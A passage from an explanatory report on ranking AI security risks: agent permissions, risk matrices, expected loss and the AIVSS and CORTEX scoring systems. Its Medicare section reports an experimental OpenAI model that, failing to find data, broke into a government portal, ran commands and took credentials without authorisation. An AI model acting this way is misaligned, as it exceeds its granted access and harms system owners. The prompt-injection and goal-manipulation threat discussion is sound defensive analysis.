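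The impact of Finding A depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose the retailer's engineers restrict the agent to the records of the 4,000 customers who have an order in progress. A leak of every reachable record would then cost 4,000 × $50 = $200,000, a tenth of the original figure. The likelihood stays at 15% because the model is unchanged and an attacker can fool it just as easily.

The saving would be somewhat smaller in practice, because investigating a leak of 4,000 records costs about the same as investigating one of 40,000. If $300,000 of the total were a fixed cost, the smaller leak would cost $470,000, which is still less than a quarter of the original $2 million. The change also requires no progress on the unsolved problem of making models ignore malicious instructions.

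The restriction has to be enforced in the database or in the software between the database and the agent. Instructing the agent to look up only current orders offers much weaker protection, because a prompt injection can override that instruction.

Permission to act matters as much as permission to read. If the agent can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval, an attacker who obtains 1,000 of them overnight takes $200,000 without seeing a single customer record. A cap of $5,000 a day on all refunds would limit the loss to $5,000 for each day that nobody notices. (AIVSS turns an agent's powers into ten factors.)

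ASD (2026) recommends explicit limits on what agents may plan and carry out autonomously, along with live monitoring and a way to halt them. Like tighter permissions, monitoring can reduce impact, provided somebody notices the attack in time. If an attacker can extract 1,000 records an hour, copying all 40,000 takes 40 hours, and a team that stops the agent after four hours loses only 4,000.

### The Medicare portal breach

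An agent can also reach systems that nobody gave it permission to enter. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays OpenAI's account of one case. In June 2026, the company was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures and began taking actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

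Early on 19 June, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It ran commands and wrote files on the website's server, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It did not access any individual patient's records.

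Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the incident "completely unacceptable" and also "minor in terms of direct implications". A risk register with one box for impact would need a single number, and on a scale from 0 to 10, a reasonable person could argue for a 2 or an 8.

The argument for a 2 is that impact means harm done, and the agent did little harm. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the information was "not particularly sensitive", and that it has since become public. The government closed the portal, which was popular with researchers, and moved the data to more secure systems, but this loss of availability was modest. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare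 Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported in late September that investigators had found no evidence of a wider compromise of the network of Services Australia, which runs the portal. Giving this breach an 8 when it exposed no one's medical records would leave little room on the scale for a breach that exposed millions of them.

The argument for an 8 is that the harm stayed small because this particular agent was looking for statistics on skin medicines. A criminal who could run commands on the same server would have looked for a way into other systems, and the credentials might have helped. Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The criminal would also have had plenty of time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, and the agency's staff first read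 the email the next day, twelve weeks after the break-in.

Early reports of low impact also deserve some suspicion. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Marles, quoted in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), said on 24 September that the system had "not been in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with an agent running commands on it.

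Even so, 2 is the better score for what happened in June. An 8 would fit a different event, in which an intruder uses a similar flaw to reach personal records. That event should be a separate finding, with a high impact and its own likelihood. No public evidence shows that the portal was connected to those records, so the team responsible would first need to find out what the credentials gave access to. If that included a system with personal data, the second event would have a very high impact and be more likely.

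Albanese's two remarks are compatible because "minor" describes the harm and "unacceptable" describes OpenAI's conduct. Marles objected to the late warning and to an agent acting without being asked. Unrequested break-ins are a reason to expect more of them, so they should count towards the likelihood of future incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also found the breach less significant for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness.

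The score also depends on whose losses it covers. An OpenAI assessor who applied the triad only to OpenAI's own systems would have scored the breach zero, since the agent stole nothing from the company and damaged none of its servers. But ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the breach led Australia to plan an AI safety regulator that could impose financial penalties. The legal and political consequences for OpenAI could be far worse than the score of 2 for Services Australia suggests.

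## Combining the two: matrices, products and expected loss

The retailer has a likelihood and an impact for each of its four findings, but it can't fix all four at once, so it has to rank them. It can look up each finding in a matrix, multiply the finding's two ratings, or multiply its probability by its cost. The last two methods are easy to confuse. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* gives the formula "likelihood × impact" for both, but they rank the retailer's findings differently.

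### Three methods and their results

In a risk matrix, every combination of likelihood and impact categories has a priority set in advance, so an assessor only has to find the right cell. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* reproduces a grid from a British defence standard, with six likelihood categories and four severity categories. An accident with Critical consequences falls in class C if its likelihood is Remote and in class A if it is Frequent. The class determines how senior a manager has to approve the risk. Assessors don't need to do any arithmetic, and the matrix's designers can build a policy into the cells. In the British grid, for example, a Catastrophic accident never falls into the lowest class, D, even if its likelihood is "Incredible".

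A team calculates the product by numbering the likelihood and impact categories and multiplying the two numbers. The retailer rates both from 1 to 5. The cutoffs are 2%, 10%, 30% and 70% for likelihood, and $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million for impact. The grid shows the product in each cell and where the four findings fall.

| Likelihood | 1: under $10,000 | 2: $10,000 to $100,000 | 3: $100,000 to $1 million | 4: $1 million to $10 million | 5: over $10 million |
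|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 70% | 5 | 10 (Finding B) | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: 30 to 70% | 4 | 8 (Finding D) | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 10 to 30% | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 (Finding A) | 15 |
| 2: 2 to 10% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: under 2% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (Finding C) |

Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost. Finding A has a 15% chance a year of costing $2 million, so its expected loss is 0.15 × $2 million = $300,000 a year. If a thousand companies faced the same risk for a year, their average loss would be roughly $300,000.

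| Finding | Likelihood rating | Impact rating | Product | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leak of customer records | 3 | 4 | 12 | $300,000 |
| B: embarrassing text | 5 | 2 | 10 | $18,000 |
| C: takeover of the build server | 1 | 5 | 5 | $150,000 |
| D: runaway usage bills | 4 | 2 | 8 | $20,000 |

Both methods put Finding A first. After that, ranking by product gives B, D, C, while ranking by expected loss gives C, D, B. If the fixes cost the same, a team that followed the products would stop people from tricking the agent into writing rude messages before it protected the server that builds all its software.

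### Why the build server comes last

Finding C would cost 750 times as much as Finding B, but its impact rating is only 2.5 times as high (5 against 2). It is also 90 times less likely, but its likelihood rating is only five times lower. C's expected loss is therefore about 8.3 times B's (750 ÷ 90), while its score is half of B's (2.5 ÷ 5).

The ratings shrink both differences, but they shrink the difference in impact far more. The impact cuts run from $10,000 to $10 million, each ten times the one below it, while the likelihood cuts run from 2% to 70%, each only two to five times the one below it. Multiplying the ratings gives a step on either scale the same influence, so the product undervalues events that are rare and very expensive. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes this as a general hazard of combining scales whose steps differ in size.

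Other designs can rate severe but unlikely events too high. *Pitfalls of Using the Wrong Risk Matrix in PHA and LOPA*, a paper on industrial process safety, describes corporate matrices with this fault, which lead companies to demand unnecessary safeguards. A team therefore can't correct its matrix by always raising the scores of rare events.

The retailer could abandon the products and give every finding in C's cell top priority. That would fix Finding C's ranking, but it would also give top priority to a one-in-a-million chance of losing $15 million, which falls in the same cell and has an expected loss of $15.

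### Cox's argument against risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that no choice of priorities completely removes this kind of problem. Its premise is that a matrix should reflect a real quantity, frequency multiplied by severity, so that a hazard in a higher band is a bigger risk.

Risk matrices have poor resolution. They can't rank two hazards in the same band, and hazards in different bands may have overlapping ranges of risk. Cox finds that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix can seldom show for certain which is the bigger risk, and may manage it for fewer than one pair in ten.

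They also cause range compression, where very different risks get the same rating. Finding A's cell covers likelihoods from 10% to 30% and impacts from $1 million to $10 million, so the expected losses in it range from $100,000 to $3 million. The cells in the right-hand column have no upper limit.

Because the ranges overlap, a matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one finding has a 9% chance of costing $9 million, and another has an 11% chance of costing $1.1 million. The first scores 2 × 4 = 8 and the second scores 3 × 4 = 12, although the first has an expected loss of $810,000 and the second $121,000.

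*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the geometry. On a graph with impact along the bottom and likelihood up the side, points with the same expected loss lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because an event with a greater impact must be less likely to have the same expected loss. The edges of the matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve has to cut through some cells. Each of these cells contains risks with higher expected losses than those on the curve and risks with lower ones.

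Krisper repeats an example that Cox drew from a US military standard. In one hazard, an ounce of fuel leaks five times an hour, and in the other, ten pounds leak once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, so the ten-pound leak is rated the higher risk because each leak is bigger, even though the one-ounce leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

Cox's most basic requirement for a minimally reliable matrix, called weak consistency, is that every risk in the top band (red) must be larger than every risk in the bottom band (green). A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal risk would pass through both. Red cells also can't lie in the lowest likelihood row or the lowest impact column. Cox adds that a small increase shouldn't take a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks should get the same colour as far as a grid allows. Only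 one three-colour pattern for a three-by-three matrix meets all these requirements: green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top-right corner, and yellow everywhere else.

The ban on red cells in the lowest row also applies to the retailer's grid, because its lowest likelihood category starts at zero. The cell containing Finding C therefore can't be red, even though a 1.9% chance of losing $100 million, an expected loss of $1.9 million, would fall in the same cell. Changing the category's range to 0.1% to 2% would help, because the smallest expected loss in the cell would then be $10,000.

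Cox's most worrying result is that a matrix can be worse than guessing when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, meaning that likelier hazards tend to do less harm. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example, a two-by-two matrix that rates a hazard Low if its frequency and severity are both low, High if both are high, and Medium otherwise. All the hazards in the example lie on the line frequency = z − severity.

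Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with a cut at 0.5, and z, the sum of each hazard's frequency and severity, is 0.75. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 each is rated Low, and its risk is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.10 is rated Medium, but its risk is 0.065. Every Medium hazard on this line has a lower risk than every Low one. Using the matrix to rank a Medium hazard against a Low one would therefore always give the wrong order, while tossing a coin would be right about half the time.

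The retailer's findings follow the same pattern, because their order by likelihood is the exact reverse of their order by impact. The products put three of the six pairs in the right order, the same number as random guessing would on average, and all three include Finding A.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). Range compression was easy to see, since risks in the Low band differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix reversed the order of Low and Medium risks only after the researchers added data points generated from a fitted curve. They concluded that the problem was limited in practice.

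However, the test was lenient. The researchers assigned each infection to a severity category by judgement, then checked the matrix against risks calculated using one value for each category. The matrix and the calculated risks were therefore likely to agree.

### Why multiplying ratings has no fixed meaning

Even with better boundaries between the cells, the product of two ratings would be hard to interpret. The retailer's ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is more than a 2 but not necessarily twice as much. Krisper, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens, points out that values on such a scale can only be compared by order, and that addition and multiplication are undefined for them. Multiplying a probability by a dollar amount does give a meaningful result, because ratios are meaningful for both, just as $4 million is twice as much as $2 million.

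Any five rising numbers would describe the order of the retailer's impact categories as well as 1 to 5 do. If the retailer used 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead and kept the same likelihood ratings, the products would be C 10,000, A 3,000, B 50 and D 40. Finding C would move from last to first even though the retailer had learned nothing new about the build server.

Weights don't solve this problem. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and consequence a weight of 0.6. Wall writes the score as (0.4 × likelihood) × (0.6 × consequence), but this only multiplies every score by 0.24, so the weights can't change the ranking. The numbers in the Army's grid fit a weighted sum instead, 0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × consequence. On the retailer's ratings, that sum gives A 3.6, C 3.4, B 3.2 and D 2.8, which is another new order.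 The ratings alone give the retailer no reason to prefer a product, a sum or a weighted sum.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Such faults are common in published work from the oil and gas industry. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel searched a database of petroleum-engineering papers for risk matrices and found 527 results, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014). They removed 120 papers published before 2000, then kept only the 68 that promoted matrices as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30.

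Most of the papers coloured their cells inconsistently so that, for example, some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Five of the 30 numbered their scales downwards, with 1 as the most serious rating, and the rest upwards. The direction of numbering can change the ranking. If the retailer numbered its scales downwards, the products would be B 4, C 5, A 6 and D 8, with the lowest number the most urgent, so finding A would drop from first to third.

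The three researchers also moved the category boundaries in an example and found that small changes could reorder the risks considerably. Similarly, if the retailer moved its lowest likelihood cutoff from 2% to 0.5%, Finding C's score would double to 10 and tie with Finding B's. Open-ended categories also caused problems, because a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million gives the same rating to a $20 million loss and a $50 billion one, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo oil-well blowout.

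The 30 papers show that people who recommended matrices often overlooked the method's faults. They can't show how often oil companies make bad decisions with matrices, because the researchers selected papers that promoted the method. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same 30 papers, adds that none of them discussed alternatives. The researchers found no published scientific study demonstrating that matrices improve decisions.

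### Do matrices help when data is scarce?

Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the study, others in the industry replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold was not persuaded and asked, "why should the goal be to keep it simple?"

*What's right with risk matrices?* gives a fuller defence. Its author, Talbot (2017), a risk specialist who helped build software that produces matrices, says that they promote discussion, keep workshops on track and work when a team has little hard data. Matrices give only a rough order of priority, and it hardly matters whether a risk in the top ten is third or fourth. In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) argues that critics often study badly designed matrices and vaguely defined risks, and that multiplying the ratings is a mistake teams can easily fix.

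Discussion can be valuable. While deciding where to put Finding C, the retailer's staff may discover that nobody knows who can install software on the build server. *Simplistic Yet Insightful Way to Present Operational Risks*, a conference paper by safety practitioners, finds that people usually agree on the consequences of an event but argue about its likelihood, and that showing the likelihood as a range makes the argument more productive. The information company Wolters Kluwer, however, would rather have people map out accident scenarios and check their safeguards than debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

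The objection about reversed rankings still applies, despite the benefits of discussion. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a matrix as a coarse early sift that directs attention to the most significant issues, but a sift is useful only if it keeps those issues. Multiplying the retailer's ratings moves Finding C from second to last, a bigger error than confusing third with fourth. In a 2017 article, Talbot adds the ratings and says multiplying them would give the same practical result, but the results differ for the retailer. Adding gives A and B 7 each and C and D 6 each, so C ties with D instead of ranking below it, but B still ranks above C.

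Poor resolution also remains a problem, and people make it worse by avoiding the ends of the scale. Talbot's 2023 article cites the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, who found that 75% of the scores chosen for information-technology projects were 3 or 4. If both ratings are 3 or 4, the only possible products are 9, 12 and 16. Talbot responds that most risks belong in the middle, because organisations have already dealt with the extreme ones and don't record the trivial ones. If so, most risks fall in the range where the matrix separates them least well.

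Scarce data is also a weaker reason for using ratings than it appears. Wall argues that experts are more useful for helping to build a quantitative model than for choosing categories. An assessor who puts Finding A in the 10 to 30% category has already made a numerical estimate. Multiplying it by the dollar range of the impact category gives an expected loss between $100,000 and $3 million. This range requires no more data than a score of 12, and it shows how uncertain the estimate is.

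### What logarithmic scales fix

On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten. A team that uses such scales for both likelihood and impact can add the ratings, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities. The Ministry of Defence's guidance includes an example in which the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adds a frequency index to a severity index.

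Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) argues that logarithmic matrices distinguish better between hazards whose risks vary widely. The UK's 2020 National Risk Register used a logarithmic matrix, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, which designed the matrix and tested how well people could read it.

The cutoffs between the retailer's impact categories already rise by factors of ten. Suppose it caps the top impact category at $100 million and uses three likelihood categories: 0.1 to 1%, 1 to 10% and 10 to 100%. Finding A then scores 3 + 4 = 7, while B and D each score 3 + 2 = 5. Finding C has a likelihood of exactly 1%, so it scores 6 or 7 depending on which category includes 1%, and either score ranks it above B and D again.

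Range compression remains, because a cell with tenfold steps in both directions covers a hundredfold range of risk, as the Ministry of Defence points out. Rankings can still be wrong, but only between neighbouring scores. On the retailer's new scale, a total of 5 means an expected loss between $1,000 and $100,000, a 6 means $10,000 to $1 million, and a 7 means $100,000 to $10 million. A finding that scores 6 can therefore be a bigger risk than one that scores 7, but one that scores 5 can't. Negative correlation is less harmful for the same reason, although it can still put findings with similar expected losses in the wrong order.

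### The limits of expected loss

Krisper would abandon matrices and work with real quantities. This avoids range compression and the arbitrary arithmetic of ratings. It also lets a team add its results, which protects against what the Ministry of Defence calls accident splitting. If the retailer recorded Finding A as two findings, injection by email and injection by chat, each with a 7.5% likelihood, both would score 2 × 4 = 8 and rank below Finding B, but their expected losses would still add up to $300,000.

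But calculating expected loss requires numbers that the team may not have. The retailer's estimate for Finding C was really "between 0.1% and 10%", so the expected loss is between $15,000 and $1.5 million. At the bottom of that range, C is the smallest of the four risks, and at the top it is five times as large as A. Talbot is right that no tool can reliably rank risks that people understand this poorly. If the team writes down the range, managers can at least see that Finding C needs investigation, whereas a score of 5 out of 25 suggests that it can wait.

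Because expected loss is an average, it also hides rare, ruinous events. The retailer has only $5 million in the bank, so it could not survive a takeover of the build server (Finding C) or the $11 million version of Finding A's leak, which has a 1.5% chance of happening in a year. Together, A and C give the retailer about a 2.5% chance of bankruptcy each year, or 22% over ten years if nothing changes. That chance can't be worked out from the expected losses of $300,000 and $150,000 alone. Findings B and D could not bankrupt the retailer.

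Wall argues that a measure of risk must also include how much the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome. In Wall's example, an organisation forecasts what earthquakes will cost it over 20 years. Given the same forecast, a manager who regards any cost above 20 units as a loss finds the risk significant, but one whose threshold is above about 27.8 units does not. The objection applies to matrices and expected loss, since both leave out the manager's preferences.

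The formula in Wall's example wouldn't help the retailer, though. It is modelled on how people actually respond to losses, and it treats a tenfold increase in loss as only about five times as bad. Finding C would therefore look even less serious compared with Finding A. A company that might go bankrupt has good reason to give very large losses extra weight instead.

Krisper's preferred method keeps the full spread of possible losses. The team enters its estimates as ranges, simulates many possible years and draws a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability of losing more than any given amount. If the four events are independent, the retailer can calculate a few points on the curve from its current estimates without a simulation. It has about a 95% chance of losing more than $10,000 in a year, a 16% chance of losing more than $500,000 and a 2.5% chance of losing more than $5 million.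 Managers can then decide how much of that risk they are willing to accept.

The curve is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. If the likelihood of Finding C were 10%, the top of its range, the chance of losing more than $5 million would rise from 2.5% to about 11%. The retailer should therefore find out who can install software on the build server before deciding whether B or D comes next.

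## Scoring systems made for AI, and what they do to the ranking

The retailer had to estimate every likelihood and impact itself. Several groups have published scoring systems that would replace some of that work with a standard form. One of them, AIVSS, starts from a finding's CVSS score and raises it according to what the AI agent can do.

### Why CVSS fits AI findings badly

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) divides the CVSS base metrics into two groups, one for exploiting a flaw and one for its impact. The exploitation metrics suit ordinary coding errors, which differ a lot in how attackers reach them.

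Attacks on language models differ much less by these measures, since most arrive over a network and many need no special access. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied CVSS version 3.1 to such attacks one at a time and found that the metrics varied too little between them.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, point out that CVSS version 3.1 has no direct way to represent some AI problems, such as an attack that drives up the cost of running a model or an agent that calls its tools in an endless loop. The retailer's Finding D, the runaway bills, is one such problem. CVSS also rates attack complexity only as low or high, so an injection that works half the time could get the same rating as one that works once in a hundred tries.

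The base score also leaves out how much an agent does without supervision. OWASP gives the example of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. In a passive reporting tool, the flaw might score 8.0. An agent with the same flaw could read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor. CVSS version 4.0 can reflect some of this difference because it has separate metrics for harm to systems other than the one with the flaw.

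### How AIVSS calculates a score

The latest version of OWASP's AIVSS appears to be v0.8, which Huang (2026) announced on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor first calculates a CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates each of ten features of the agent as 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited or 1 if fully present.

| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if |
|---|---|---|
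| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | It has none, or can only read | It has broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems |
| Language | It accepts only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts drive its plans and actions |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Many signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
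| Non-determinism | It follows fixed rules | Its behaviour varies widely and its guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Its logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers across sessions |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It works within a complex group of agents |
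| Self-modification | It cannot change itself | It can alter its tools or write and run code |

The ten ratings add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. Two formulas then give the score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first term, 10 − CVSS, is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum score. The factor sum determines how much of that gap the uplift fills. AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS, so Critical starts at 9.0 and High at 7.0.

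The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if somebody has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. OWASP sets this value so close to 1.00 because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language, so an attacker can use a published example almost unchanged. Attackers can also use AI agents to turn a description of a weakness into a working attack.

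The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the team has tested and can enforce. The default is 1.00, because defences for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. OWASP goes no lower than 0.67 because it holds that no defence can anticipate everything an unpredictable agent might do. The designers chose that figure by consensus, and OWASP calls it provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

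OWASP's most striking example is goal manipulation. Over many conversations, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers, and the monitoring doesn't notice. The attack takes skill and does little harm, so its CVSS score is only 2.1. The assistant gets 1 for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 for autonomy and 0 for the other three, which makes 6.5. With the default multipliers:

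uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The finding moves from Low to barely High. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goal. Under the scoring rules, an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets 0.5, and that description arguably fits this assistant better. A 0.5 would lower the overall score to 6.7, which is Medium.

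### What happens to the ten examples

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks for agents, all with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical |
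| Access control violation | 8.7 High | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 High | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 High | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 High |
| Untraceability | 5.3 Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 Low | 6.5 | 7.1 High |

CVSS rates three of the ten examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP tells users not to rank findings within a band by their decimals, so a team using AIVSS would have seven findings tied for first priority. Of the 45 possible pairs of examples, CVSS puts 36 in different bands, while AIVSS does so for only 21.

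The uplift barely changes the CVSS order for this list, although OWASP says it can reshuffle that order significantly. Only cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, and users should treat them as equal because both are Critical. The AIVSS bands never reverse the CVSS order of any two findings on this list.

The formula causes the bunching. With a factor sum of 6.5 and a multiplier of 0.97, the uplift adds about 63% of the difference between a CVSS score and 10, so the gap between any two scores shrinks to about 37% of its original size. Flaws that CVSS scores at 4.0 and 9.0 come out at 7.8 and 9.6, so a five-point gap becomes about 1.8. Risk matrices have the same range compression, and here it gets worse as agents become more powerful. Once the factor sum reaches 7.5, as it does in seven of the ten examples, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 is rated High unless the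 team has defences in place.

OWASP's formula multiplies the gap between a flaw's score and the top of the scale, so the mildest flaws gain the most points. This doesn't match OWASP's description of an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, which implies multiplying the flaw's own score. If the assistant's abilities raised the goal-manipulation flaw's own score by 63%, it would go from 2.1 to 3.4 and stay Low. Under the actual formula, tool misuse gains only half a point, even though the agent is far more powerful there, because it starts so near the top of the scale.

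Some of an agent's power is also counted twice. In the tool misuse example, the agent's links to internal development systems raise the CVSS score because an attacker could then damage those systems. The same links also give the agent the maximum score for tools and for working with other agents.

### How good is the defence of AIVSS?

The examples assume no effective mitigation, though real teams usually have some for at least some findings. If all ten had strong mitigation, all ten would be Medium. With partial mitigation, eight would be High and two Medium. Different defences on different findings would spread the scores out, but much of the ranking would then depend on the mitigation rating. For example, orchestration exploitation with strong defences would score 6.7, below the 7.1 for goal manipulation with none. That order could be right if the defences are strong, but it depends on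 a provisional number.

The examples also illustrate severe risks, so they may not resemble a team's ordinary list. For an agent with a factor sum of only 2, the same five-point gap would shrink to about four points, so AIVSS would preserve most of the differences between flaws. It preserves the least of those differences for highly autonomous agents, which it was built to score.

The best argument for AIVSS is that teams can use the uplift to decide when to restrict the agent instead of patching the flaw. When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises teams to reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory. In the goal-manipulation example, removing the assistant's long-term memory and its ability to modify itself, and limiting it to narrow context, would lower its factor sum to 4 and its score to 5.2.

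This is good advice, but a team can follow it with only the CVSS score and the list of factors. Combining them into one number hides the difference between a bad flaw in a weak agent and a mild flaw in a powerful one. Teams should always record the parts separately, which OWASP's text makes optional but its machine-readable report format requires.

A December 2025 survey of the project's contributors doesn't support the example scores very well. OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but the respondents helped build the system, so it isn't really external. They ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, though its example scores 7.1, the lowest of the ten, and they ranked cascading failures low, though that example scores 9.4. The contributors probably had a more harmful kind of goal manipulation in mind than the few inaccurate answers in the example. If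 so, a team can't use 7.1 as the score for goal manipulation in general and has to score its own scenario.

Changes between versions also make scores hard to compare. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, was still using version 0.5 in August. That version averages the CVSS score and the factor sum, so it can lower a score as well as raise it. In one calculation, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 comes out at 6.3 (Medium), which implies a factor sum of about 4. With the same inputs, version 0.8 would give 9.3 (Critical).

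### How much likelihood the score contains

AIVSS contains some information about likelihood, but much less than a yearly probability does. The CVSS metrics for exploitation describe how easy an attack is, and the mitigation factor partly reflects how often defences would stop one. Only the threat multiplier accounts for whether attackers are using the weakness.

That multiplier affects only the uplift, so it matters least for the worst flaws. In the supply chain example, the score would be 9.8 if attackers were exploiting the weakness and 9.5 if the attack were purely theoretical. For goal manipulation, the same change would lower the score from 7.2 to 4.7. Published examples of prompt injection are easy to find, so most prompt injections would get a multiplier of at least 0.97, which barely distinguishes one from another.

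Non-determinism always adds to the factor sum, so it can raise a score that it should lower. An agent that behaves unpredictably may ignore a malicious instruction 99 times out of 100.

The retailer can see what is missing by scoring Finding A, the leak of customer records. Suppose the leak has a CVSS score of 8.7. The support agent gets 1 each for autonomy and language, 0.5 each for tools, context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, and 0 for the rest, for a total of 4.5. With the default multipliers, Finding A scores 9.3.

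If the retailer then learned that its chance of being targeted had risen from 30% to 45%, the score would still be 9.3. It would probably also stay the same if engineers cut the number of records the agent could read from 40,000 to 4,000, because the leak would still count as a serious loss of confidentiality under CVSS and the agent's other features wouldn't change. That cut would reduce the expected loss from $300,000 to about $30,000. An assessor could count the restriction as partial mitigation and lower the score to 7.7, but the form has no field for the number of records at stake.

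Finding B, the embarrassing text, shows the opposite problem. It scores 0 for confidentiality, integrity and availability impact, so its CVSS score is 0. Its AIVSS score is 4.4, the same score any harmless quirk of that agent would get.

AIVSS is therefore closer to a severity score than a risk score. The retailer could use it to describe how dangerous its agent would be in an attacker's hands, but it would still need its own estimate of how likely an attack is. It also couldn't rank Finding A directly against Finding C, the takeover of the build server. The build server isn't an agent, so Finding C has only a CVSS score, and OWASP warns that the two kinds of score are not directly comparable. (The project is also drafting decision trees, under a method called SSVC, to turn its bands into actions.)

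### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) starts from likelihood and impact instead of CVSS. It is designed to compare very different failures, such as a chatbot that invents facts and a recommendation system whose accuracy declines as its users change. It sorts failures into 29 groups, based on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents, and builds a score in five layers.

The first layer multiplies likelihood by impact and applies an exponential function to the result, which gives large risks more weight than the product alone would. This could suit a company like the retailer, which might not survive its worst losses. Later layers adjust the score for the setting, the applicable legal rules, the system's technical exposure, the conditions of its deployment and the risk that remains after defences.

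The last layer deals with uncertainty. It combines the evidence using Bayesian methods, which revise a probability as new information arrives, and then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the score many times with randomly varied inputs. This gives a spread of possible scores, so a team can see when a risk with a moderate average score has a small chance of being disastrous.

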